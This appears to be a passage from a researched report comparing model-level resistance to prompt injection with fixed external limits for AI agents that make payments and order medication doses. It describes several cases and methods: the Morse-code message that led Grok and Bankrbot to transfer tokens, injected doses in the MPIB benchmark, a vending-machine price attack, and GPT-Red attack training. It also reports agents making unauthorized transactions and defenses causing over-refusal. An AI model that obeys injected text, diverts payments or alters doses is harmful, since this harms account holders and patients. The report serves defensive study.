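The players had all agreed to the game, so the payout was a prize rather than a theft. Models have changed a great deal since 2024, so the contest is a poor guide to how often such attacks work now. It still illustrates why a low attack success rate can be misleading. Only one message in 482 succeeded, or about 0.2%, but it won the entire prize. By the end of the game, a message cost $444.36, less than 1% of the prize.

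In May 2026, the chatbot Grok had a cryptocurrency wallet from which a trading bot called Bankrbot could send tokens. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* records that a user reportedly asked Grok to translate a Morse code message that contained an instruction to send tokens. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* describes how Grok posted the translation publicly, addressed to Bankrbot, which carried out the instruction. Bankrbot sent 3 billion DRB tokens to the attacker's wallet, and the attacker did not need to steal the private key that controls Grok's wallet.

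TodayOnChain's *How one trader used morse code to trick Grok* puts the value of the transfer at $155,000 to $200,000 and reports that most of the funds came back. Public blockchain records confirm the transfer, but how the attacker caused it is less certain because that account relies on posts on X. The attacker's message created a new payment, with an amount and a recipient that Grok's operators had never approved, rather than inflating an existing one.

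### An overpayment without an attacker

Agents can also overpay by accident. In February 2026, a trading agent called Lobstar Wilde gave away its entire holding of a cryptocurrency token when it should have sent a small gift. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* reports that its creator, Nik Pash, had given it an X account and a wallet with $50,000. People who saw its posts created a token named after it and put 5% of the supply into its wallet. The agent began sending small gifts of these tokens to people who asked for help.

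One user asked for 4 SOL, the Solana cryptocurrency, and said an uncle needed treatment for tetanus. The intended gift was worth roughly $300, but the agent sent about 53 million tokens with a market value of about $441,000.

Pash attributed the mistake to a crash that occurred when a tool name exceeded a length limit. The crash prevented the agent from saving its recent history, so after the restart it had its long-term notes but no record of the large holding already in its wallet. It bought a few tokens for the gift, checked the balance, mistook the whole balance for the new purchase, and sent all of it. The balance was correct, so checking that the number came from a reliable source would not have revealed the mistake.

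Reports disagree about the size of the error. Sikder (2026), in *AI Crypto Bot "Accidentally" Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*, reports that the agent sent 1,000 times the intended number of tokens, worth about $250,000. The recipient reportedly got only about $40,000 for them, probably because there were too few buyers for such a large quantity. The explanation of the cause also depends on Pash's account. Edge & Node's *The 450000 lesson no one asked for* adds that the published analysis ruled out deliberate prompt injection. It also blames a decimal error, which does not fit well with the mistaken balance in Pash's explanation.

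The user's story prompted the gift, but it did not include a request for hundreds of thousands of dollars. A limit of $1,000 per transfer would have blocked the payment without anyone needing to know whether an attack or a crash had caused it. However, the limit would have needed a reliable token price, because the agent was sending tokens rather than dollars.

### How strong the evidence is for inflated amounts

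None of these cases shows injected text increasing a payment the user wanted while still sending it to the right payee. There is much stronger evidence that injected text can divert payments. *AutoDojo* and the ElizaOS study both got AI agents to send money to an attacker's account in tests, and the Grok case shows that injected text can cause an unauthorized transfer of real funds.

Motive probably explains part of the difference. If an agent pays a supplier too much, the supplier gets the extra money and an outside attacker gains nothing. A dishonest supplier can raise the invoice total openly, so hidden text would be useful mainly when a person also looks at the invoice. The person could then see a total of 400 euros while the agent reads 900. Positive Security showed that a bank's assistant will read white text in an invoice, although that text did not contain a false amount.

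The *AutoDojo* attack counts as successful when the agent pays the attacker's account, even if it pays only 0.01. Such a test can measure how often attackers divert payments, but not how far they could raise an amount.

Inflated amounts are still a realistic risk. A model may copy both the amount and the account number from the same invoice, and if injected text can change one, it could plausibly change the other. But nobody appears to have measured how often injected text inflates amounts, and a company that guards only against large amounts would miss diverted payments that an attacker keeps small.

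## The case for making the model resist manipulation

The main argument for making the model itself resist manipulation is that a range check misses manipulated values that stay within the allowed range, such as a 900-euro payment on a 400-euro invoice. Catching that error requires reading the invoice and understanding what the company ordered. A clerk could do this, but in an automated system the model is often the only part that reads the whole record before the payment is made.

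*MPIB*, the benchmark for medical prompt injection, includes an example of a model catching such an error. A man has signs of organophosphate poisoning, which some pesticides cause. Text added to the question tells the model to give atropine, the correct antidote, and then 10 milligrams of naloxone, a drug that reverses opioids. Llama-3.1-8B recommended both drugs. Qwen-2.5-72B recommended the atropine but objected to the naloxone because the case gave no clear sign of opioids. Doctors may give up to 10 milligrams of naloxone in total for a suspected opioid overdose, so a limit based only on the drug could have let this dose through.

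A manipulated price can also pass a range check. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a test attack on an AI agent that ran a vending machine in the company's office. The machine had a minimum price of $0.50, and the attack got the agent to cut an expensive item to exactly that price. It also got the agent to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50. A limit tied to each item's cost would have helped, but someone would have had to foresee the need for it.

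Making the model resist manipulation would require less foresight from hospitals and companies than setting limits, because a resistant model protects every use at once. Hospitals set limits for each drug, and companies set them by currency and type of payment. Resistance also covers outputs that no numerical limit can catch, such as the phishing message from bunq's assistant or the recommendation of oxycodone for a cough in the study by Lee and colleagues.

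To resist manipulation, a model has to ignore planted instructions and notice when a fact in the record is false or doesn't fit. These are different abilities, and developers mostly train and test the first.

### How developers build resistance

Developers can rank the text a model receives by its source. Their own instructions come first, the user's request second, and documents and tool results last, since those should count only as information. The surrounding software labels each piece of text with its source. Developers state the ranking in the standing instructions, train the model to follow the higher-ranked source when two conflict, or do both. Microsoft also isolates untrusted text with a technique called spotlighting, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Marking data makes injection harder, as David C accepts, but the model has only a learned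 tendency to follow the ranking.

Another method is to train the model on attacks. OpenAI does this with GPT-Red, a model that it trained to write injections and doesn't release:

1. OpenAI builds simulated tasks. Each one specifies which text the attacker controls, such as the body of an email, and what counts as a successful attack.
2. GPT-Red writes an injection, sees how a defending model responds, and tries again.
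3. Training rewards GPT-Red when an attack works. It rewards the defending models when they resist and still complete the original task.
4. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find stronger and more varied attacks to earn its reward.
5. OpenAI then uses GPT-Red's attacks to train the models it sells.

Rewarding the completed task matters because a model could otherwise resist every attack by refusing to work. OpenAI reports that the training did not reduce the model's general abilities. One type of attack, which imitates the model's own reasoning, worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from 2026.

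Training a model on more attacks does not always make it more resistant, however. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained copies of a small model on attacks from two tools. One tool had found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. When the researchers tried three unfamiliar attacks on 40 tasks chosen for their known weaknesses, the worst attack hijacked 19 tasks for the copy trained on the larger set and 11 for the other. The larger set produced the weaker defense in three of the four setups. The researchers attribute this partly to repetition, since the tools tended to reword a few tricks that already worked.

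The PIPETTE system rewards the attacking tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check before each action whether it serves the user's request. After this training, standard attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who kept rewriting their text for about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 weak tasks.

Developers can also use a smaller model or a classifier to check text for signs of an injection before the main model acts on it. The filter then blocks, rewrites or flags suspicious text. David C warns against filters that look for known phrases, because an attacker can reword an attack in countless ways. Blocking a suspicious document also withholds any information in it that the agent needs. Under one attack, a filter called PromptGuard stopped slightly more injections than PIPETTE did, but the agent it protected completed only 16.19%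 of the tasks its users had set.

Cleaning retrieved documents should avoid that problem, because the cleaner removes the injected instructions and leaves the facts. This is hard in medicine because guidelines consist largely of instructions, such as how many milligrams to give per kilogram, and the cleaner has to tell real instructions from planted ones.

### How the defenses performed on medical questions

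*MPIB* tested versions of these defenses, except training on attacks. Its 9,697 items come from medical exam questions and questions about published research. Only 1,226 contain attacks, 644 direct and 582 indirect. The rest are 2,734 ordinary questions and 5,737 borderline ones, many with obscured symptoms or details, which help show whether a defense makes a model refuse legitimate questions.

The direct attacks may claim urgency or medical authority. The indirect attacks put false material, such as an invented guideline update, in a document supplied with the question, so the results for these attacks apply only to cases where the model has already retrieved the poisoned document.

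A language model judged the harm in each answer, scoring it from 0 (safe) to 4 (catastrophic). *MPIB* calculates two rates from these scores. The attack success rate is the share of attacked answers that scored 2 or more, which means they could at least mislead someone. The clinical harm event rate is the share that scored 3 or more, which means they could cause serious harm. The choice of rate matters a lot for indirect injection, where Qwen-2.5-72B without defenses had an attack success rate of 53.1% but a clinical harm event rate of only 7.8%.

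The experiment covered 13 open models, seven general and six medical, all old by 2026 standards. It compared four defenses. Stricter instructions told the model to prioritize its developer's instructions over retrieved documents. An input filter used a small model to remove commands from the user's question while keeping the medical content, and a document cleaner did something similar for retrieved text. The last defense combined the filter and the cleaner. The table gives the rates of serious harm for two models.

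| Defense | Qwen-2.5-72B, direct | Qwen-2.5-72B, indirect | Llama-3.1-8B, direct | Llama-3.1-8B, indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.7% | 7.8% | 76.1% | 20.3% |
| Stricter instructions | 67.2% | 1.6% | 86.6% | 21.9% |
| Input filter | 50.7% | 4.7% | 70.1% | 20.3% |
| Document cleaner | 65.7% | 6.2% | 76.1% | 17.2% |
| Filter and cleaner | 56.7% | 4.7% | 80.6% | 23.4% |

Stricter instructions reduced serious harm from indirect injection for five of the 13 models, including Qwen-2.5-72B, but increased it for the other eight. They also increased serious harm from direct injection for Llama-3.1-8B. The input filter reduced serious harm from direct injection for every model, but the lowest rate for direct injection across all models and defenses was still 50.7%.

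Defenses can also make a model's answers worse. In 14 cases, Llama-3.1-8B answered safely without a defense but harmfully after the input filter removed the patient's details and left the injected instruction in place. Some defenses also led to needless refusals. With the filter and cleaner combined, the medical model Meditron-70B wrongly refused 33.6% of ordinary questions, up from 16.0%.

The high rates for direct injection deserve little trust because the judge returned a valid score for only 72.8% of attacked answers, and *MPIB* counts every invalid score as harmful. Meditron-7B's rate of 98.5% means that 66 of 67 answers were counted as harmful, but the additional analyses imply that the judge validly scored only eight of the 67 and rated seven of those as seriously harmful. By the same arithmetic, 26 of the 51 answers behind Llama-3.1-8B's undefended rate had no valid score.

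The choice of judge mattered even more. Excluding invalid scores, the main judge rated 59.7% of Qwen-2.5-72B's undefended answers to direct attacks as seriously harmful, while two other judges rated none that way. Two doctors who rated 300 answers agreed 97.3% of the time on whether the harm was serious, but that shows only that they were consistent with each other.

Invalid scores affect the indirect figures for Qwen-2.5-72B less, but those figures are small. The fall from 7.8% to 1.6% is a change from five harmful answers out of 64 to one.

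*MPIB* also provides little evidence about doses. Most of its 644 direct attacks concern emergencies, and only 44 concern medication. None of its indirect attacks are in the medication category.

In July 2026, the researchers ran a limited check on newer models. Under indirect injection without added defenses, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave no seriously harmful answers, but the judge classed about 80% of their responses as refusals. Under direct injection, their serious-harm rates were 62.7% and 70.1%, in the same range as the older models. These rates come from the same unreliable judge. The absence of serious harm under indirect injection is encouraging, but a model that refuses this often is not much use to a doctor.

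### Injection results in the 2026 system cards

Developers publish test results for new models in documents called system cards. The best results to compare come from a benchmark by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security flaws. The benchmark consists of attempts to trick agents into harmful acts such as leaking data, destroying files and making unauthorized payments. Anthropic reported its results in the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, and OpenAI reported its own in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

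| Model | Success in 1 attempt | Success within 15 attempts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | Anthropic, using 1,130 attacks |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | Anthropic, using 1,130 attacks |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | Anthropic, using 1,130 attacks |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not given | 27.0% | OpenAI, using 1,810 attacks |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not given | 8.5% | OpenAI, using 1,810 attacks |

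GPT-6 Astra's 8.5% is not directly comparable with Claude Opus 5's 2.0% because the two developers used different sets of attacks, and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on OpenAI's set. Both cards show a large improvement within a year.

GPT-6 Astra scored even higher in OpenAI's internal tests, resisting 99.79% of indirect attacks and 99.99% of direct ones. An attack with a 0.21% chance of success would have only about a 3% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 tries, so Gray Swan's attacks were probably harder to resist than OpenAI's.

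Indirect attacks also succeeded more often than direct ones against GPT-5.6 Sol. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that the model's failure rate was 3.77% for indirect attacks and about 0.05% for direct ones. *MPIB* found the opposite pattern, but it scored the medical harm in an answer, while OpenAI tested whether the attacker could override the model's instructions or redirect an agent.

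Anthropic also tested Claude Opus 5 against attackers who refine their text after seeing how a model responds. In coding tasks, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but with 200 attempts per scenario, the attacker succeeded at least once in 13 of 40 scenarios. That fell to four scenarios when probes inspected tool results for injected instructions. In web browsing, 3.70% of attempts succeeded, and with ten attempts per scenario, the attacker succeeded at least once in 11 of 129 scenarios.

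In the browser test, no attack succeeded when Anthropic turned on its strongest safeguards. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* treats this as a possible solution. But those safeguards include a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls, so the result doesn't show what the model can resist by itself. No attack succeeded against Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, with the safeguards on either, even though 29.7% of attempts succeeded without them. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, zero successes would be compatible with attacks succeeding in up to 2.8% of scenarios.

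A low attack success rate may also not carry over to other models and settings. VentureBeat reports that no attack succeeded in 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment in February 2026. In a graphical interface without safeguards, the attacker's chance of success reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Against the later Claude Opus 4.8, 7.03% of attack attempts succeeded in coding tasks, although the test may also have changed.

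Some models resist manipulation far better than others. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that in Gray Swan's public comparison, attackers' success rate within 15 attempts ranged from 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Open models generally did worse, which matters to hospitals that want to run one on their own computers to keep patient data private.

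None of these injection results covers doses, and the cards don't give a separate injection rate for payments. OpenAI tested for unauthorized transactions in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol made such transactions in 38.0% of tests, but in 7.4% when its instructions said when to ask the user for approval. The rate for GPT-6 Astra fell from 6.8% to 4.3%. Written instructions can evidently work well in newer models, at least against mistakes of this kind.

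### Whether a low rate is enough

David C objects that none of these methods creates the missing boundary between instructions and data. He compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a program that can be tricked into using its special powers for someone who lacks them. For example, a stranger with no access to a company's account can email a payment agent that has access and try to trick it into making a payment. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and thinks developers can only reduce the risk. He writes that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

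Developers largely accept that they cannot guarantee protection against prompt injection. The Decoder notes that OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved. But developers argue that published attack success rates overstate the danger. Anthropic points out that its test attackers can practice on the test scenarios and get many attempts. A real attacker usually doesn't know the details of the target system, and each failed attempt raises the chance of detection. OpenAI adds that its method scales, because each stronger version of GPT-Red can help train a more resistant model.

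The point about detection is weaker than it looks, because GPT-Red refined its text on a simulated copy of the vending machine before attacking the real one, so its failed attempts happened where the machine's operator would not have seen them. A stranger might lack the system description and close simulation that GPT-Red had. But an attacker can also reach many targets with one text, since Anthropic says a single injection on a public web page can compromise any agent that reads it.

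OpenAI's claim about scaling has better support, since newer models from both companies resist attacks much better than older ones. But the tests may miss many weaknesses that a stronger attacker could exploit. When GPT-Red and human testers attacked GPT-5.1 in the same scenarios, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of them and the humans in only 13%.

A test of current models on realistic dosing and payment tasks would settle the dispute. An independent attacker, using methods the developer had not used in training, would try to change the numbers while keeping them within the permitted limits. The researchers would compare the final tool calls with those from runs without an attack, and check that the model still completed its legitimate tasks.

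If attacks caused fewer wrong numbers than the model's own mistakes do, even with new attackers, there would be a strong case for relying mainly on the model. If each new attacker raised the rate of wrong numbers again, David C would be right that resistance can only supplement other safeguards. Gray Swan's benchmark already includes unauthorized payments, so a natural first step would be to record whether the amount changed.

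## The case for fixed dose limits outside the model

If a child may receive at most 270 milligrams and an AI agent orders 2,700, a few lines of ordinary code can compare the two numbers and block the order, regardless of the wording in the referral letter or chat.

Training a model to resist manipulation means preparing it for attacks that nobody has invented yet. A fixed dose limit works the same way whether the wrong dose came from a fake guideline, hidden text or the model's own mistake. Even if an attacker completely controls the model's output, an order for 2,700 milligrams still has to pass the check against that limit.

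Ordinary code is also more reliable at arithmetic. *User Beware*, a case series on dosing for patients with kidney impairment, explains that language models approximate doses by matching patterns in their training text, and that the same prompt can produce different answers. Code that multiplies 15 by 18 gets 270 every time, and a hospital can test it with doses just above and below each limit.

The code that enforces fixed dose limits only has to rule out the most harmful doses, which is much easier than finding the right one.

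### What the code does with an order

The range check sits between the agent's tool call and the system that stores medication orders, and the agent must have no other way to write an order. The code then works through these steps:

1. It reads the drug, dose, unit, route (by mouth or into a vein, for example) and frequency from separate fields. It rejects the order if a field is empty or ambiguous, as "1.250" is.
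2. It converts the dose to a standard unit. For a paracetamol liquid with 250 milligrams in every 5 milliliters, 5.4 milliliters becomes 270 milligrams.
3. It fetches the patient's weight, age and kidney function from the record and ignores any values in the chat or the tool call.
4. It looks up the limits for that drug, route and age group in a table that pharmacists maintain and the agent cannot edit. If the table has no entry, it rejects the order.
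5. It compares the single dose, the daily total and the length of treatment with those limits.
6. It passes the order, warns a person or blocks the order.

Unit conversion is easy to neglect. Ghafouri's rule-based checker caught every tenfold change but missed most unit swaps. *Paracetamol*, a dosing guideline from Perth Children's Hospital in Australia, warns that confusing milligrams with milliliters has caused tenfold overdoses of the intravenous drug in young children. The hospital's infusion contains 10 milligrams per milliliter, so a nurse who gives 150 milliliters instead of 150 milligrams gives ten times the intended dose.

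The daily total has to include every active order for the same drug. Otherwise an agent could place two orders of 270 milligrams, each within the limit, and the child would get 540. Some products combine paracetamol with other drugs, and their paracetamol counts towards the total too.

Designers should be careful about what a block reveals to the agent. If the error message includes the 270-milligram maximum, a manipulated agent can adjust its next order to stay within it. Sending the blocked order to a person is safer than letting the agent keep trying.

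### A child on paracetamol

Perth Children's Hospital allows 15 milligrams of paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) per kilogram by mouth every four to six hours, up to 60 milligrams per kilogram a day. Whatever the child weighs, no single dose may exceed 1,000 milligrams and no daily total may exceed 4,000. For an 18-kilogram child, about five years old, the limits are 270 milligrams per dose and 1,080 per day.

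To get the daily total per kilogram, the code divides 24 by the number of hours between doses, multiplies the result by the dose, and divides by the weight.

| Order | Single dose | Daily total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270 mg every 6 hours | 15 mg/kg | 60 mg/kg | Pass |
| 2,700 mg every 6 hours | 150 mg/kg | 600 mg/kg | Block |
| 270 mg every 4 hours | 15 mg/kg | 90 mg/kg | Block, unless the child is in hospital with severe pain |
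| 270 mg every 3 hours | 15 mg/kg | 120 mg/kg | Block |

The order for 2,700 milligrams could poison the child with the first dose. MHRA's *Liquid paracetamol for children* (2011), a review by the UK medicines regulator, puts the likely threshold for toxicity at 150 to 200 milligrams per kilogram, though it stresses that the threshold is uncertain and varies between children.

The order for 270 milligrams every three hours is harder to notice because each dose is correct, so a check of single doses alone would pass it. The child would get eight doses a day, or 2,160 milligrams. The MHRA cites a literature review that concluded doctors should consider liver injury when a child has received more than 75 milligrams per kilogram a day for at least two days.

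The four-hour order shows how a permitted dose and a permitted interval can together exceed a daily limit. Perth Children's Hospital allows doses of 15 milligrams per kilogram, given four hours apart, but six such doses a day exceed the ordinary daily maximum. The guideline makes an exception for inpatients with severe pain, who may have up to 90 milligrams per kilogram a day for at most 48 hours. To apply that exception, the code needs a record of where the child is, why the child is taking the drug and when the higher dose began.

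Kidney function can also affect whether an order passes. If a child's creatinine clearance, a measure of how well the kidneys filter the blood, is below 10 milliliters per minute, the guideline calls for doses eight hours apart. Three doses of 15 milligrams per kilogram total 45 milligrams per kilogram a day, so the first row's order for doses every six hours should no longer pass.

Official sources disagree on the daily maximum. NHS Scotland's *Paediatric Analgesia Dose Guidelines* allow up to 75 milligrams per kilogram in 24 hours. The three-hour order exceeds that limit, the Australian limit and the Australian exception, so the disagreement doesn't affect this case. It would affect an order that came to 70 milligrams per kilogram in 24 hours, so a hospital has to choose one source in advance instead of letting the agent pick whichever guideline permits its dose.

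### Methotrexate once a day instead of once a week

Patients with rheumatoid arthritis and other autoimmune diseases take methotrexate once a week. If injected text changed a 10-milligram order from weekly to daily, the single dose and the highest daily total would both still be 10 milligrams. The order would pass both tests from the paracetamol example, although the patient would now take 70 milligrams a week. The table therefore needs a weekly maximum for methotrexate or a rule about how often patients may take it.

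People make this mistake without any attacker. MHRA's *Methotrexate once-weekly for autoimmune diseases* (2020) records 11 UK reports of serious poisoning from accidental daily use between January 2006 and July 2020. Some of the reported overdoses were fatal. The true number is probably higher, because the count covers only reported cases. The European Medicines Agency notes that reports kept arriving after earlier safety measures.

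Some cancer treatments require daily methotrexate, so a complete ban on daily dosing would be wrong. *Harm and death associated with methotrexate errors* recommends that ordering software default to a weekly schedule. If a clinician selects a daily schedule, a hard stop should hold the order until the clinician enters a suitable cancer diagnosis.

This rule needs a change before a hospital applies it to an AI agent, because an agent that picks up the wrong frequency from injected text could also invent a diagnosis to justify it. The code should look for the diagnosis in a field of the patient's record that the agent cannot edit, or wait for a doctor to enter it.

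### How often staff override dose warnings

Staff usually override soft-limit alerts. In the pump data from Souza and colleagues, they overrode about 93% of these alerts and 97.8% of the alerts for a sudden large change in the infusion rate. *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* found a somewhat lower rate for newborns, with staff overriding 8,075 of 10,168 alerts (79%) for exceeding a soft maximum.

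Prescribers also often override dose alerts in ordering systems. In adult intensive care units at one hospital, they overrode 93% of 1,525 alerts for doses at least 5% above the maximum. The trade publication EHRIntelligence reports that clinicians in one study overrode all 37,100 alerts that recommended a change of dose.

Override rates can be much lower. *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists’ Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems* covers 46,212 medication alerts in Saudi Arabia, where alerts about the maximum single dose were among the most common. Physicians overrode 22% to 29% of all alerts, depending on the type of visit, but the study doesn't give a separate rate for dose alerts. The pump and intensive-care data date from 2020 or earlier, so rates today could differ.

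Most overrides seem to be reasonable. According to PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, reviewers judged almost 90% of the intensive-care overrides clinically appropriate. In the study that EHRIntelligence describes, reviewers considered only 12.5% of the alerts about dose changes appropriate, so doctors had good reason to dismiss most of them.

Even so, inappropriate overrides can outnumber the alerts prescribers heed, even if they are a small share of all overrides. In the intensive care units, prescribers overrode 1,418 alerts and heeded 107. If reviewers found slightly more than 10% of the overrides inappropriate, prescribers wrongly dismissed at least 140 alerts. Becker's Hospital Review reports on a related study of 2,448 overrides in intensive care, in which patients had more adverse drug events after inappropriate overrides than after appropriate ones.

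By Souza and colleagues' count, hard limits accounted for 68% of the alerts that led staff to reprogram a pump, even though hard-limit alerts were the rarest kind, at about 2.5 per 100 infusions. This count is biased in favor of hard limits because it treats every attempt to exceed one as a success, even if staff then programmed the pump by hand. The data also can't show how many of the original entries would have hurt a patient.

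The difference between hard and soft limits matters more for an AI agent than for a nurse. A nurse who overrides a warning may have information about the patient that the pump's software lacks. A warning that a manipulated agent could dismiss would offer no protection. A soft limit on an agent's orders therefore makes sense only if the warning goes to a person, and the override rates suggest that this person will usually override it unless false alarms are rare.

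### A hard stop that delayed treatment

Turning every limit into a hard one can cause problems, as a 2010 randomized trial by Strom and colleagues shows. The trial concerned the blood thinner warfarin and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which can cause serious bleeding when taken together.

The trial assigned 1,981 clinicians at two academic medical centers in Philadelphia either to a new alert that was almost a hard stop or to standard practice. An alert counted as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. In the new-alert group, 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) were successful, compared with 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the standard-practice group.

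Penn Medicine reports that the university's review board ended the trial after about six months because four patients in the hard-stop group got necessary treatment late. Two had to wait for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports delays of up to three days. According to Penn Medicine, none of the four was harmed.

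The trial supports both sides. The near-hard stop changed what clinicians ordered about four times as often as standard practice did, and there were four delays among 194 alerts, or about 2%. But the main result measures reorders, not bleeds, so it can't show whether the alert prevented more harm than it risked. The trial tested an alert for a dangerous combination of drugs. A limit on dose size might cause fewer delays, since a doctor can usually order a lower dose immediately.

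Other evidence suggests that alerts help on balance. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies, including some on dose limits, and found that almost all reported better prescribing. But a rule that protects patients from too much of a drug can leave some of them with too little. In one exception, infections at the surgical site increased after a hospital introduced an alert to shorten the use of preventive antibiotics in heart surgery.

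This is a reason to set hard limits at doses that no patient should receive, with a warning range below them. Perth Children's Hospital allows a first dose of up to 30 milligrams per kilogram, which is 540 milligrams for the 18-kilogram child. A hospital could warn a person about single doses above 270 milligrams and block those above 540. This would still block the order for 2,700 milligrams, which is five times the limit, while allowing a doctor to order a first dose between 270 and 540 milligrams.

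### Wrong doses within the limits

The most serious objection to fixed limits is that they miss manipulated doses that stay within the limit. The further a patient's correct dose is below the limit, the larger the error that can go undetected. Suppose a hospital sets the limit 10% above the highest usual dose. The check will catch any increase of more than 10% for a patient who needs the highest usual dose, but a patient who needs a quarter of that dose could be given up to 4.4 times the correct amount without exceeding the limit.

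In *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management*, Kuitunen, Kärkkäinen and colleagues (2022) measured this effect in a neonatal intensive care unit in Helsinki. They set soft limits for several high-risk drugs at 1.1 times the highest usual dose. They then programmed pumps for two imaginary babies, weighing 1 and 3.5 kilograms, first with correct infusion rates and then with errors modeled partly on incidents in the unit.

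| Programmed rate | Orders that triggered an alert |
|---|---|
| Correct | 0 of 32 |
| Ten times too high | 32 of 32 |
| Two or five times too high | 38 of 64 |
| Rate meant for a different drug | 24 of 98 |

The limits caught every tenfold error with no false alarms, but they missed two-fifths of the twofold and fivefold errors and three-quarters of the mix-ups between drugs.

For example, the usual dose of the opioid fentanyl for babies born at 37 weeks or later is 0.5 to 2 micrograms per kilogram per hour, and the alert limit was 2.2. A baby who should get 0.5 could get four times as much without an alert. Babies born earlier should usually get no more than 1, but the same limit applied to them, so double their highest usual dose would not trigger an alert.

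The test is small and its errors are simulated, but the same arithmetic applies to attacks. If injected text makes a model add 30% or 40% to a dose, such a limit would catch the change only in patients whose correct dose is already close to the maximum. *MedGuardBench* (2026) argues more broadly that existing safety filters give the same result for the same text regardless of the patient, and that medication safety needs a check that depends on the patient.

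The danger of an altered dose that stays within the limits depends on the drug. The MHRA considers 10 to 15 milligrams of paracetamol per kilogram effective. If a doctor wanted 10 and injected text raised the dose to 15, an 18-kilogram child would get 270 milligrams instead of 180, which would rarely matter. Fentanyl can slow or stop a baby's breathing, so a fourfold increase within the limits could be fatal.

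Hospitals can reduce the gap between the right dose and the limit by making limits more specific. A separate fentanyl limit of 1.1 for premature babies, calculated with the same formula, would catch the doubled dose. The table can also include the reason for treatment, since a drug's dose often depends on the condition being treated. However, each distinction adds an entry for pharmacists to maintain.

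Another option is to compare the new order with the patient's last one. A rise in fentanyl from 0.5 to 2 micrograms would stand out as a fourfold increase even though both doses are allowed. But the infusion pumps in Souza and colleagues' study already gave alerts for large changes in rate, about 20 per 100 infusions, twice as many as soft-limit alerts. Doctors in intensive care change doses constantly, so most of these alerts were probably false alarms.

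The comparison should work much better for long-term prescriptions. Someone who has taken methotrexate once a week for three years has a stable record, and a change to daily use is rare enough to justify a phone call. A first prescription has no earlier dose to compare against, so the other limits have to be sufficient on their own.

### False weights and missing limits

A per-kilogram limit is reliable only if the weight is correct. Suppose the agent supplies the weight, and text in the prompt gives the 18-kilogram child's weight as 67 kilograms. The per-kilogram limits would then allow 1,000 milligrams per dose and 4,000 a day. The fixed maximums would stop anything higher, but 4,000 milligrams a day is 222 milligrams per kilogram of the child's real weight. That is almost three times the level at which doctors should consider liver injury, according to MHRA's source.

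Fetching the weight from the record removes this opening, but the record can be wrong too. If someone enters the child's weight of 40 pounds as 40 kilograms, the code will accept 600 milligrams every six hours, or 133 milligrams per kilogram of actual body weight a day. If the agent can copy values from notes into the weight field, an attacker could try to cause the same error with an imported note. An agent that orders drugs should therefore not be able to change the weight.

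The hospital ordering system described in *Using a computerized provider order entry system to meet the unique prescribing* checks a child's weight in several ways. If the weight is missing, the system prompts the user for it before they can order a drug. It warns them if the weight is below the 3rd percentile or above the 97th for the child's age, and also if it differs by about 10% from the previous value. A weight of 40 kilograms for a five-year-old would trigger both warnings.

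Each test can also catch errors that the other misses. Someone could avoid the 10% warning by changing the weight gradually, since eight increases of just under 10% more than double it, but the growth curve check would flag the result. If an AI agent's order relies on a suspicious weight, the system should hold the order until a person has weighed the child or confirmed the entry.

The code must also use the right kind of weight. Perth Children's Hospital bases paracetamol doses for overweight children on ideal body weight, which is lower than their measured weight. The record system in *A Quality Initiative to Improve Appropriate Medication Dosing in Pediatric Patients* calculates ideal and adjusted weights and, where possible, preselects the appropriate one for children with obesity. A check that used the latest measured weight would allow doses that are too high for these children.

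Dose tables can be out of date or incomplete. The MHRA changed the UK instructions for children's liquid paracetamol in 2011 because the old age bands were so wide that a single dose could range from 7.7 to 34.3 milligrams per kilogram, depending on the child's weight. Code that still used the old instructions would have approved doses at more than twice the recommended amount. Every entry should have a source and a review date, and orders that rely on an expired entry should go to a pharmacist. Hospitals can also use simulated orders to look for gaps.

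A missing dose limit is a bigger risk than an outdated one if the software lets the order through. Hospitals in Souza and colleagues' data used the pump's drug library for between 73.2% and 99.3% of infusions. Staff ran the rest in manual mode, and an AI agent should have no equivalent of that mode.

The strictest solution is a closed drug list, where the agent can order only drugs whose limits pharmacists have entered and checked. Doctronic, for example, uses a drug list for its prescription renewals. A closed list keeps out dangerous drugs that the agent has no reason to order, so an agent that handles routine refills couldn't order thalidomide at any dose. But the agent becomes less useful, because a person has to handle everything that isn't on the list.

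### Studies that combine language models with dosing rules

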